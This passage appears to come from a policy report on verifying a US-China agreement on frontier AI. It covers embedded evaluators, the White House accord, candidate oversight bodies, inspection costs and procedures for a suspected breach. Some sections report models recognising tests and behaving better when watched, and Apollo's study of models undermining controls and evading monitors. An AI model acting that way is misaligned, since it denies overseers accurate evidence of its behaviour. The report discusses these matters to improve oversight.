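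OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the longest of these projects, which examines whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies models' inner workings, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

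| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, under a pledge of ongoing access | Six people for four months | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027 |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Selected models, tests and documents |
| Main limits | No customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | OpenAI chooses which staff it can speak to | OpenAI approves models, documents and staff in advance |
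| Publication | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions | Two reports; OpenAI can redact evidence but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal messaging system, and none of the four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety practices. The second omission is more serious because this check was the first purpose Amodei had given for embedding evaluators. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so it may still widen them.

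Even when evaluators have generous access, the public may be unable to check their conclusions. In a separate study that began before the September pledges, METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details would help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about.

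That argument would be stronger for a report meant for Beijing. METR's contract did let it disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. An agreement between rivals should allow at least the same disclosures, so that each government knows which conclusions it has to take on trust.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee receives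 both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The outside auditor matters most to other governments, but the accord doesn't name a common auditor or set a method for the tests. The companies do promise to meet regularly to work out standards.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* criticises the accord's wording. Its author worked for the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, which by law can accept only agreements that are effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the accord, the companies say they "believe each company should" adopt the four layers, and nobody can prove that a company has violated a statement of belief. They use the firmer "will" only for their meetings. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of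 the bargain as "police yourselves".

The criticism is legally correct, but the accord has had some practical effect, since OpenAI cites it as one reason for its November assessments. To use it in an international agreement, governments would first have to turn each "should" into a specific, checkable claim.

### When a model recognises a test

Even an evaluator with all the access it wants could get misleading results, because some models notice that they are being tested and behave better. In October 2025, the Greek news site LiFO reported Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5, now an old model, had shown signs of recognising an artificial situation in about 13% of automated scenarios. Apollo's more recent work with OpenAI also found that a model's awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how it behaves.

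Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real and never in one it recognises as a test (these rates are invented for illustration). If it recognised none of 1,000 test scenarios, evaluators would see about 50 failures. Recognising 13% would lower that to about 44, a small undercount, but recognising 90% would lower it to about five. With 90% recognition and only 100 scenarios, there would be a 60% chance of seeing no failures.

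Evaluators try to make their scenarios look more like ordinary use, and they can also look for evidence outside the tests. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models have tried to undermine controls during real work inside the company, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. A similar problem emerged in 2015, when Volkswagen's diesel engines were found to contain software that recognised emissions tests. Researchers had measured the cars' exhaust on the road and found higher emissions than in the tests. The equivalent check for AI uses a company's internal records, so it requires much deeper access than testing a model through an interface.

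Scores also depend on how evaluators run a test and analyse the results. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analytical choices gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A government that wanted to look harmless could report a low estimate without falsifying data.

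The international network of AI institutes has studied this problem by having several institutes test the same models. In its first joint exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, on whether it invented details missing from a supplied text, and on its use of several languages. Small differences in how the institutes set up the tests affected the results. A second exercise, in early 2025, tested two models in ten languages with more than 6,000 translated prompts. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English, and AI systems used to grade the answers sometimes disagreed with human graders. A third exercise, that July, covered AI agents and focused on testing methods rather than on which agent did best.

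These exercises used models that anyone could examine, and the participants had no reason to deceive one another, so the results offer little guidance on testing a rival's secret model. They do show that two institutes cannot simply exchange scores. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* recommends that AI companies agree on shared ways to run public tests and sign a joint report of the results. It cites Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings since 1997. Carmakers take part voluntarily because a good rating helps sell cars, but a company with a secret AI model lacks this incentive because it is not selling the model.

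### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

AI companies currently invite their own evaluators. Critics quoted by CNBC compare this to asking the biggest banks to protect the public from a financial crisis. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, one of its evaluators, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they evaluate.

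METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. METR's *Updates* records funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR's critical reviews of Anthropic are good evidence that an invited evaluator can publish unwelcome findings. But METR still depends on companies for access, and a company that disliked a report could decline to invite it again.

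Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, although Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that Anthropic considers the comparison imperfect. American regulators keep resident examiners at the largest banks. The banks pay fees to the regulator, but the regulator chooses the examiners and the law requires the banks to give them access to their records. None of these arrangements applies to METR's team. Jacob Krell, who works for a security firm, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", since they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

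More staff and legal powers would help evaluators, but banking also shows the limits of both. One regulator had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in London lost the bank more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation later found that the bank had left important information out of what it gave the regulator.

Governments could stop companies from choosing their own evaluators by charging every large developer a fee and having a regulator assign the evaluators. This would answer most of the criticism that the oversight serves the companies. It would not satisfy a rival state, which has no more reason to trust the other country's regulator than to trust the company itself.

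### Evaluators from a rival country

Neither the United States nor China is likely to give the other's evaluators the kind of access employees have soon. Anthropic withholds its model architecture even from METR, partly because METR's staff may also work with other developers. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export, even inside the United States. Chinese companies would have similar reasons to refuse and would also fear revealing how they obtained their chips.

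China has let American inspectors see sensitive business records before, under pressure. For more than a decade it blocked a US regulator from inspecting the accounting firms that audit Chinese companies listed in New York. It agreed in 2022, after Congress passed a law threatening to bar those companies from American exchanges, and the inspectors examined the files in Hong Kong. Ordinary accounts are far less sensitive than a frontier model, and the United States has no comparable threat over AI because it already restricts chip exports to China. Still, the case suggests that a neutral location and a narrow set of files can make an inspection acceptable.

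There are at least three ways to organise evaluations across the border:

| | National teams, shared method | Paired teams | Neutral third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests a Chinese model | Chinese evaluators | Chinese and American evaluators together | Evaluators whom both governments accept |
| What Washington must trust | China's evaluators | What its own people see | The third party's skill and honesty |
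| Secrets exposed to the rival | Test results | Whatever the visitors see | Few, unless the third party leaks |
| Nearest precedent | Joint tests by the institutes, without China | New START's reciprocal visits | IAEA inspectors |
| Main weakness | A government can order a false result | Visitors may be intelligence officers | Few qualified people, and a tempting target for spies |

National teams are the easiest to start with. The two countries' teams could first test the same openly published model, such as one from DeepSeek. If one team scored it at 70% and the other at 50%, they would have found a difference in method before either had revealed anything secret. But agreement on an open model would not prove that either team was honest about a closed one.

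A visiting government could improve on this by supplying some of the questions itself and keeping them secret. MINT Research describes a privately run test in which, in the words of three Google DeepMind employees, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The employees expect this secrecy to matter most for cybersecurity and for tests by governments. Confidential computing on equipment that both sides trust could also protect the Chinese model. The visitors would still need proof that they were testing the model named in the declaration.

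Paired teams work well for checking simple factual claims, such as whether a test took place before release. An American and a Chinese evaluator could watch the test together in a room that contained no training data or research plans. Paired teams would be much less suited to auditing safety practices, which requires wide reading and frank interviews.

In theory, a neutral evaluator would be best for audits, but it would have to recruit from a small field. Many of the experienced organisations are American or British, and Beijing might not consider them neutral. The evaluator would also hold secrets from both China and the United States. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with both countries' test results would attract far more capable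 attackers.

In the example agreement, the two governments could begin with national teams that use a common method and accept some of each other's secret test questions, and then compare results on dangerous abilities. For some years, each government would probably have to rely on the other's regulator to audit whether companies keep their safety promises. Each would therefore learn whether a rival's model had passed the agreed tests long before it could be confident that the company had kept its promises.

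## Choosing a body to run the system

An agreement on declared training runs would require somebody to do at least six jobs: set the reporting form, receive the completed reports, test models, inspect sites, assess the science and judge whether a country has broken the agreement. The IAEA does most of these jobs for nuclear material, which may be why people often ask for one agency to do them all for AI. Other fields divide them up. On climate change, one body (the IPCC) assesses the science and another receives governments' emissions reports. The staff of the nuclear test-ban organization in Vienna collect data and leave governments to judge it.

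Dividing the work among several bodies makes sense for AI because each job has different requirements. A body that assesses the science benefits from worldwide membership and can publish nearly everything it writes. A body that receives notices of future training runs has to keep those notices secret, which becomes harder with every government that can read them. Whoever sets the reporting form must be able to change it within months. Inspectors need a legal right to enter private buildings in two rival countries, which no AI organisation has today.

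### A commission of two

The simplest way to get both countries into one body is to create one just for the two of them. Officials from the two governments would meet on a fixed schedule, and a small joint secretariat, like the one in the War on the Rocks case, would do the daily work.

Argentina and Brazil have run something similar since 1991. Both had pursued secret nuclear programmes, and they set up a joint agency, ABACC, in Rio de Janeiro to check each other's nuclear material. Each country's inspectors visit the other's plants. The agency has a small permanent staff and borrows most of its inspectors from the two governments. The precedent fits the United States and China somewhat less well, since Argentina and Brazil had both recently left military rule and their relations were improving.

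A joint body can take months to start even when both leaders want it. Trump and Xi set up their Board of Trade after their summit in May 2026, and The Straits Times reports that it first met, by video, on 13 November. The board took about six months to meet even though it could draw on existing trade ministries. A commission that had to hire engineers both governments trusted would probably take longer.

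The body would also have to agree on a text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of their September deal. The wording is almost the same, except that the White House describes a dialogue and an incident channel for "SI", while Beijing uses "AI". That difference is harmless in a press release, but a reporting form in two languages would have to define its central term.

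The commission's main advantage is that only two governments would see the secrets. But two equal members have no way to break a tie, and either can end the arrangement by withdrawing. The commission would also exclude Malaysia and other countries that host chips.

### Organisations with only one of the rivals

The British, American and other AI institutes already work together in a network, which has run the joint tests of models and AI agents. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and in December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain coordinates it, and the other founding members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

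Scholefield and colleagues would give such a network the power to pause a model's development, a power the existing network lacks. They also quote the UK institute's view that evaluations cannot yet act as a "certification" that a system is safe. The institutes are much better placed to agree on how to run tests than to decide what should be allowed based on the results.

China is outside the network but has a rough counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together several Chinese research institutions. The network could invite the association to a joint test of an open model without admitting China.

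The G7 and the OECD also include the United States but not China. OECD staff know how to design a questionnaire and analyse the answers, but they publish the reports they receive, so they would be the wrong people to hold confidential training plans. They could help with the public part of a form, and any government could copy their questions without joining the OECD.

The G20 includes both the United States and China. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that Britain wants to use its coming G20 presidency to build a regulatory "coalition of the willing", and that Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to outline his ideas at the December summit in Florida. Xi and Trump are expected to meet there too, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). The G20 would be a good place to announce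 a body, but it is poorly suited to running one because it has no permanent staff and its agenda changes with each presidency. Britain's coalition may also consist mainly of countries that already agree with it.

### What the United Nations can do

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. One is a panel of 40 scientists, whom the Assembly appointed the following February over American objections. (It is separate from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which wrote the 2025 brief on verification.) The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to all member states.

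The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. The report warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also describes a problem for governments, which need good evidence before they act but may get it too late. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and one of the panel's chairs, said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

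Delegates met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July to discuss the findings. Stanciuc (2026), in *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules*, notes that the EU's AI Act was still one of the few binding frameworks in force at the time. The meeting did not add another, and the Assembly had asked the chairs for a summary of the discussion rather than a negotiated agreement. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, writes that the UN's initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation and that nobody there is discussing a treaty. The panel's next annual report will inform a second dialogue in New York in May 2027.

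A yearly report is slow for this subject, but the panel can also write shorter briefs on fast-moving issues. One on verification could be very useful, since American and Chinese officials might accept a finding about, for example, the accuracy of power meters more readily from the panel than from each other.

McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, doubts that the panel can keep to its "strictly scientific, non-political mandate", because deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is political. This is a strong criticism of the panel's broad advice on how countries should develop AI, but it matters less for a question that engineers can settle by experiment.

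### China's new organisation

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed the organization a year earlier. Others signed later, including Iran, Vietnam and Togo on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and South Africa. By one Chinese estimate, these members account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. The United States has not joined.

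WAICO's founding agreement limits it to civilian AI. It is supposed to help members build their skills, match countries that need AI services with those that offer them, and align technical standards. Magliveras lists no power to collect confidential declarations or carry out inspections. SESEC found that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance after the signing.

The WAICO agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it, which worries Magliveras. Members try to reach consensus, but if they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide, as long as two-thirds of all members are present. With 29 members, 20 make a quorum and 14 votes can carry a decision. With only three members, two could decide everything. WAICO can accept money from companies and individuals if its governing council approves.

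Any state may join WAICO, including the United States and China, but an American government that rejects "globalist" regulation is unlikely to send its companies' training plans to an organisation in Shanghai. WAICO could be more useful for reaching countries that would ignore a form designed by the G7, such as Malaysia, where Chinese companies rent computing power. If WAICO asked its members to report these rentals in the same format that the United States and China used, it would cover rentals that the two-country commission would miss.

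### A body that the industry pays for

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind and now chairs it, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. He modelled it on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American brokerage firms and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), companies would fund the body. At first they would volunteer their models up to 30 days before release, and its staff would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Once the tests had proved reliable, any frontier model would have to pass them before it could be sold in the United States, wherever it came from. Independent members would hold a majority on the board. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown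 if dangers grew.

He hoped to have it running by the end of 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella publicly praised the plan. Within three days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on the same model, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, had helped develop the proposal, according to Fortune (2026). The SEC would oversee the body because no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September did not create such a body.

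Ball (2025) suggested an earlier, more voluntary version of this idea in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Government-approved private bodies would certify developers who chose to take part, and in return those developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. That would give companies a reason to join without a new regulator, though victims of misuse would lose a possible source of compensation.

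Ramos, a former senior official at UNESCO, objects that Hassabis's plan would give AI companies too much influence over how the body is run and financed. Companies that profit from a product, she argues, should not be the only ones deciding how much risk society accepts. An independent majority on the board partly answers her objection. But half a dozen companies would fund the AI body, and any of them could disrupt its work by leaving. FINRA supervises more than 3,000 firms, so no single firm can easily deprive it of money or experts. Ramos also asks whether joint decisions to hold back products would break American competition law.

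Her alternative is a public institution with enough skilled staff. President Trump has issued an order asking frontier companies to give the government access to models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. She thinks that assessing models so quickly would take far more expertise than the government has. Probably the best argument for an industry body is that it could pay enough to attract these experts.

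The body would be lopsided as an international one, because Chinese companies that wanted American customers would have to show their models to American testers, while American companies would have no similar obligation to China. China would have good reason to call that a trade barrier. The body would make more sense as the American half of an exchange between national testing teams. Hassabis himself told a conference in Dublin in October that the world would eventually need some kind of international standards body, according to The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’*.

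### A new treaty agency

A treaty could create an agency with both countries as members, a right to inspect, its own engineers and a guaranteed budget. No existing candidate has all of these, but creating a new agency would take years. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA opened in July 1957. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, after more than a decade of talks, and it took effect in April 1997. If the largest training runs kept doubling every six months, they would grow 256-fold in four years.

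An agency would also attract spies. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers after catching them near the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. An agency holding plans for frontier training runs would be a more valuable target. Each new member state would also appoint delegates and staff who might leak those plans.

Some of the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above a certain size. This goes well beyond an inspectorate and would stop private development at the frontier, so it belongs to the debate about a pause.

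| Body | Both rivals inside? | Powers now | Technical staff | Secrecy | Speed | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China commission | Yes | None; only a dialogue exists | Would have to hire | Best, with two readers | Months to start | Two governments |
| Network of AI institutes | US only | Compares tests | Strong in some national institutes | Each institute guards its own data | Months per exercise | National budgets |
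| OECD and G7 | US only | Voluntary public reports | Policy analysts | Poor, because they publish | Roughly yearly | Member governments |
| UN panel and dialogue | Yes, as UN members | Assesses and discusses | 40 scientists | Not designed for secrets | Yearly, with briefs in between | Modest |
| WAICO | China only | Civilian cooperation | Still forming | Untested | Untested | Dues, gifts and fees |
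| Industry-backed body | US-led | None yet | Could pay market salaries | Depends on its distance from its funders | Perhaps months | AI companies |
| Treaty agency | If both ratify | Whatever the treaty grants | Would have to hire | Harder with every member | Years | Members' dues |

### What inspecting 100 data centres would need

The two large inspectorates give a rough idea of the cost. These are rounded figures for recent years:

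| | IAEA safeguards department | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About €160 million | About €80 million, for the whole organisation |
| Staff | About 900, including nearly 300 inspectors | About 500, including more than 100 inspectors |
| Sites covered | Over 1,300 | About 5,000 industrial sites |
| Work in a normal year | Over 3,000 field activities | About 240 industry inspections |
| Budget per site | About €123,000 | About €16,000 |

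Monitoring 100 data centres would require about €12 million and 70 people at the IAEA's ratio of money and staff to sites, or €1.6 million and ten people at the OPCW's. The OPCW-based estimate is certainly too low, because inspectors would visit the average chemical site only once in about 20 years. Even the IAEA's roughly two activities per site would be infrequent for training runs that can finish in a month.

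A better estimate starts from the visits themselves. Suppose that each visit takes four inspectors three days and that an inspector can spend 100 days a year on site. Suppose also that every inspector needs two colleagues to analyse records, maintain equipment and run the office, as at the IAEA, and that each employee costs €180,000 a year in salary, travel and overheads. All of these are assumptions, and they produce only an order of magnitude:

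| Visits to each of 100 sites | Inspector-days a year | Inspectors | All staff | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a year | 2,400 | 24 | 72 | €13 million |
| Every three months | 4,800 | 48 | 144 | €26 million |
| Every month | 14,400 | 144 | 432 | €78 million |

Even monthly visits would cost about as much as the UK AI Security Institute, and less than the $139 million spent on computing for a single run at the example agreement's threshold. If engineers with the right skills cost twice as much, the total would be €156 million.

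The equipment could cost more than the staff. A trusted facility for re-running parts of a training run would need 3,000 chips, which would cost about $90 million at $30,000 each, and the two countries would probably each want their own facility. This is very little compared with what companies spend on data centres. It would be harder to find 144 inspectors who understand AI clusters, are acceptable to both governments, and prefer inspection work to a job in a data centre. The OPCW generally limits employment to seven years, which brings in people with recent experience but loses those who know the job best.

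A first attempt could be much smaller, and a joint commission could manage it. Visiting the 20 largest sites every three months would take about 29 staff, ten of them inspectors, and cost about €5 million a year.

### Who gets a seat

At WAICO's launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needs a seat, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Most countries have no frontier developer, but an escaped AI agent can still harm their hospitals and banks. OpenAI's intrusion into an Australian government system showed that even a close American ally may wait months to hear about such an incident.

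Supporters of a small club reply that two governments have authority over nearly all the developers and therefore control nearly all the relevant information. They add that neither will share a training schedule with 190 other governments. Coe and Vaynman's theory supports them, since each additional government that sees the information adds to the risk of exposure without making cheating easier to detect.

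This argument overlooks the risk that a commission of only the United States and China could set thresholds and definitions that suit their own companies, with no other country in a position to object. Countries that feel excluded can also refuse to help. The commission would need information from Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates about chips on their soil, and would have little to offer in return if they had no say.

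However, a seat does not give a country control over AI development. McNeil points out that a country can build its own data centres and still depend on American chips, cloud services and models. Likewise, it could vote in every UN debate on AI without influencing the next training run in California. For many governments, a right to receive warnings would be more valuable than a vote on a declaration.

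Several arrangements could combine a small club with a wide membership. In the least ambitious, the joint commission would publish a yearly summary of how many runs the two countries declared, how many entries raised questions and how many of those questions remain open. Outsiders would have to trust the two rivals to produce an accurate summary. The rivals' opposed interests offer some protection against a misleading one, though both might prefer to keep quiet about an embarrassing accident.

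Other countries could also receive specific rights without joining. A country that hosts rented chips could see the declarations about its territory. If an AI agent entered a country's systems, that country could demand an answer within a fixed time.

The IAEA offers a more formal solution. Its Board of Governors has 35 seats. The outgoing board fills 13 with countries among the most advanced in nuclear technology, worldwide or in their region, and the full membership elects the other 22 to represent the regions. The OPCW's executive council similarly reserves some places for countries with large chemical industries. An AI agency could reserve some seats for the countries with the most computing power and elect the rest. That would give poorer countries a real share of the decisions, but it would need a treaty, and the countries with reserved seats would still have to let a wider group see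 some evidence.

Argentina and Brazil created a joint nuclear inspection agency, then months later signed an agreement that brought in the IAEA, which also inspects their plants and draws its own conclusions. The United States and China could similarly include a clause in a two-party agreement allowing a neutral body to audit the commission's work after a few years. The clause would require little of them at the start, and other governments could later press them to honor it.

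### Matching bodies to jobs

| Job | Most plausible body now | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the form | A US-China working group, borrowing from the OECD's questions | The two may leave out whatever embarrasses both |
| Receiving reports | A national regulator in each country, which passes on the agreed parts | Both countries need new laws first |
| Testing models | National institutes, using shared methods | A government can dictate its institute's result |
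| Inspecting sites | Nobody yet; paired teams could try a few sites | Inspectors may also be spies |
| Assessing the science | The UN panel | Its subject is very broad, and Washington opposed its appointment |
| Judging compliance | Each government separately | Each is judging its rival and may see what it wants to see |

This division relies heavily on the United States and China, because no wider body can yet protect their secrets. Nearly everything it needs already exists. The two countries could appoint the working group through the Treasury's dialogue with China, and the UN panel could begin a brief on verification without anyone's permission.

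The argument against dividing the work among six bodies is that it can hide a violation. An inspector may find slightly too few chips at one site, while a regulator receives an odd power reading and an institute tests a model that is stronger than its declared training would suggest. Each finding could have an innocent explanation, but somebody who saw all three would be much more suspicious, and a single agency would be more likely to have such a person. Passing information between six bodies also creates more opportunities for delays and leaks.

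An independent agency can also contradict its most powerful members. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, although the United States insisted that it had. His finding was correct, but it did not stop the United States from invading.

A joint secretariat could take over part of this role if every regulator, institute and inspection team had to send it their unexplained findings. Its staff could then connect a missing rack of chips with a surprising test result, but they would still owe their jobs to the two governments they might have to contradict.

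## Responding to a suspected breach

Without a procedure for handling unexplained findings, the two governments will have to invent one while one side is already under suspicion. The example agreement comes from Daley's War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative* (2026), which calls for the parties to define a significant breach and its consequences in advance. The two governments also need to settle who decides and how the accused government can answer.

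### What to settle in advance

Breaches can range from a company filing a form three days late to a government hiding a run of 10^27 FLOP at a military site. The parties could treat late forms and misplaced chips as errors to correct within a week. They could reserve "serious breach" for an undeclared run above the threshold, a knowingly false declaration, or a refusal to answer questions or admit inspectors. Refusal has to count as serious because the evidence is often at the site that the accused party won't open.

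Daley adds harder questions, such as how large an undeclared run the checks must detect, how reliably and how soon. Any answer will leave gaps, which opponents can present as proof that nobody can verify the agreement. Daley proposes testing the checks beforehand, on assumptions both sides have approved, with disclosed funding and independent repetition. Governments would then know roughly how often each check fails before they have to argue about a real case.

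The secretariat would probably report what the evidence shows and leave each government to judge it. The accused government needs to know what evidence it may have to answer. When the IAEA asked to see two suspicious sites in North Korea in 1993, the government objected that they were military and that the request relied on another country's intelligence. A government accused of breaching an AI agreement would likely raise both objections. The parties could agree that either may submit intelligence, but that a request for a visit must also rest on evidence the secretariat can check itself.

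### From a question to a response

Suppose that one country has declared that a data centre only runs finished models, and its power meters show a week of unusually steady work. The secretariat could follow these steps, with time limits chosen here for illustration:

| Step | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The secretariat asks the host government what the site was doing | 2 days |
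| Clarification | The company's engineers explain and supply totals or hashes from their logs | 4 days |
| Managed access | Inspectors visit, or a trusted facility re-runs part of the work | 5 days |
| Formal finding | The secretariat calls the matter explained, unexplained or a breach | 3 days |
| Response | Each government chooses from a list agreed in advance | From day 14 |

Most cases should end within the first week with an ordinary explanation, such as a large customer having rented the whole site. The company could keep working during the inquiry but would have to stop deleting records from the period in question. A finding of "unexplained" is useful because without it the secretariat would have to either clear a government or accuse it of lying.

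### Whether the answer comes in time

An undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips takes 29 days. Quarterly inspections are about 91 days apart, so a run that starts at a random time has a 32% chance of overlapping with one. If it starts the day after an inspection, it will finish about two months before the next one. Daley calls detection "information, not a warning" when it comes after a company has trained and copied a model.

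The procedure takes another 14 days, so the secretariat must raise its query by day 15 to reach a finding before the run ends. Monthly checks would meet that deadline about half the time. Weekly checks would raise the query by day 7 and produce a finding by day 21, leaving eight days to act. But 300,000 chips could finish the run in ten days, before even weekly checks could lead to a finding.

Faster checks therefore need to be paired with a duty to declare a run before it begins. On its fifth day, a 29-day run has used only about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still below the threshold. If the duty applied only after a run crossed the threshold, the government could truthfully reply that no such run had taken place. If the company must declare any run it plans to take past the threshold, officials can ask on the first day how large the job will become. A computing provider could also ask to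 see the declaration before granting access, as in the UN board's proposal.

### Why most alarms will be false

More frequent checks produce more false alarms. If the secretariat reviews 100 sites every month, it carries out 1,200 reviews a year. If 1% of those reviews raise an alarm for an innocent reason, there will be about 12 false alarms a year.

Suppose that a real breach happens once a century and that the review catches it nine times in ten. That adds an average of 0.009 real alarms a year, so

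> chance that an alarm is real = 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 12) ≈ 0.07%

or about one in 1,300. An official who treated each alarm as proof of cheating would be wrong almost every time, although the review makes a mistake at only one site in a hundred.

A second check of a different kind helps a great deal. After an alarm from the power meters, for example, officials could compare the company's log with a recording of the site's network traffic. The table assumes that each further check is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently:

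| Checks that must all raise an alarm | False alarms a year | Share of real breaches caught | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 12 | 90% | 0.07% |
| Two | 0.12 | 81% | 6% |
| Three | 0.0012 | 73% | 86% |

With two checks, the secretariat would face a false alarm about once in eight years instead of once a month, though it would also miss more real breaches. Harack and colleagues recommend combining tools for a similar reason, since each is imperfect. The benefit depends on the checks producing false alarms independently. If unusual cooling equipment sets off false alarms in both, so that the second check rules out only half of the false alarms from the first, the chance that an alarm is real rises only to about 0.13%.

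The result also depends on how often a government expects the other side to cheat, and nobody knows the true rate. An official who expects a breach every five years would put the chance of a breach at 1.5% after one check and 57% after two. Two governments could therefore have the same evidence, agree on the accuracy of every instrument and still disagree about whether to worry.

The first response to a suspected breach should be a question, because twelve accusations a year would probably end the agreement. Asking the same number of questions would take almost no effort and soon become routine. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that errors in nuclear reports were common and that closer investigation normally cleared them up (IAEA, 1993).

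### North Korea's first declaration

Blix was briefing the council about an unresolved case. North Korea had submitted its first declaration of nuclear material on 4 May 1992, reporting that it had extracted a small quantity of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the leftover waste, and by July they had found that the two did not match. The analysis suggested that North Korea had extracted plutonium several times and had not declared all of it, but could not show whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms.

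Extracting a kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, which is much harder to hide than the plutonium. According to a United Nations account, the United States gave the IAEA satellite pictures of two structures missing from the declaration. IAEA officials had visited one of them in September and seen a one-storey building with military equipment inside, but pictures taken during its construction showed a lower floor.

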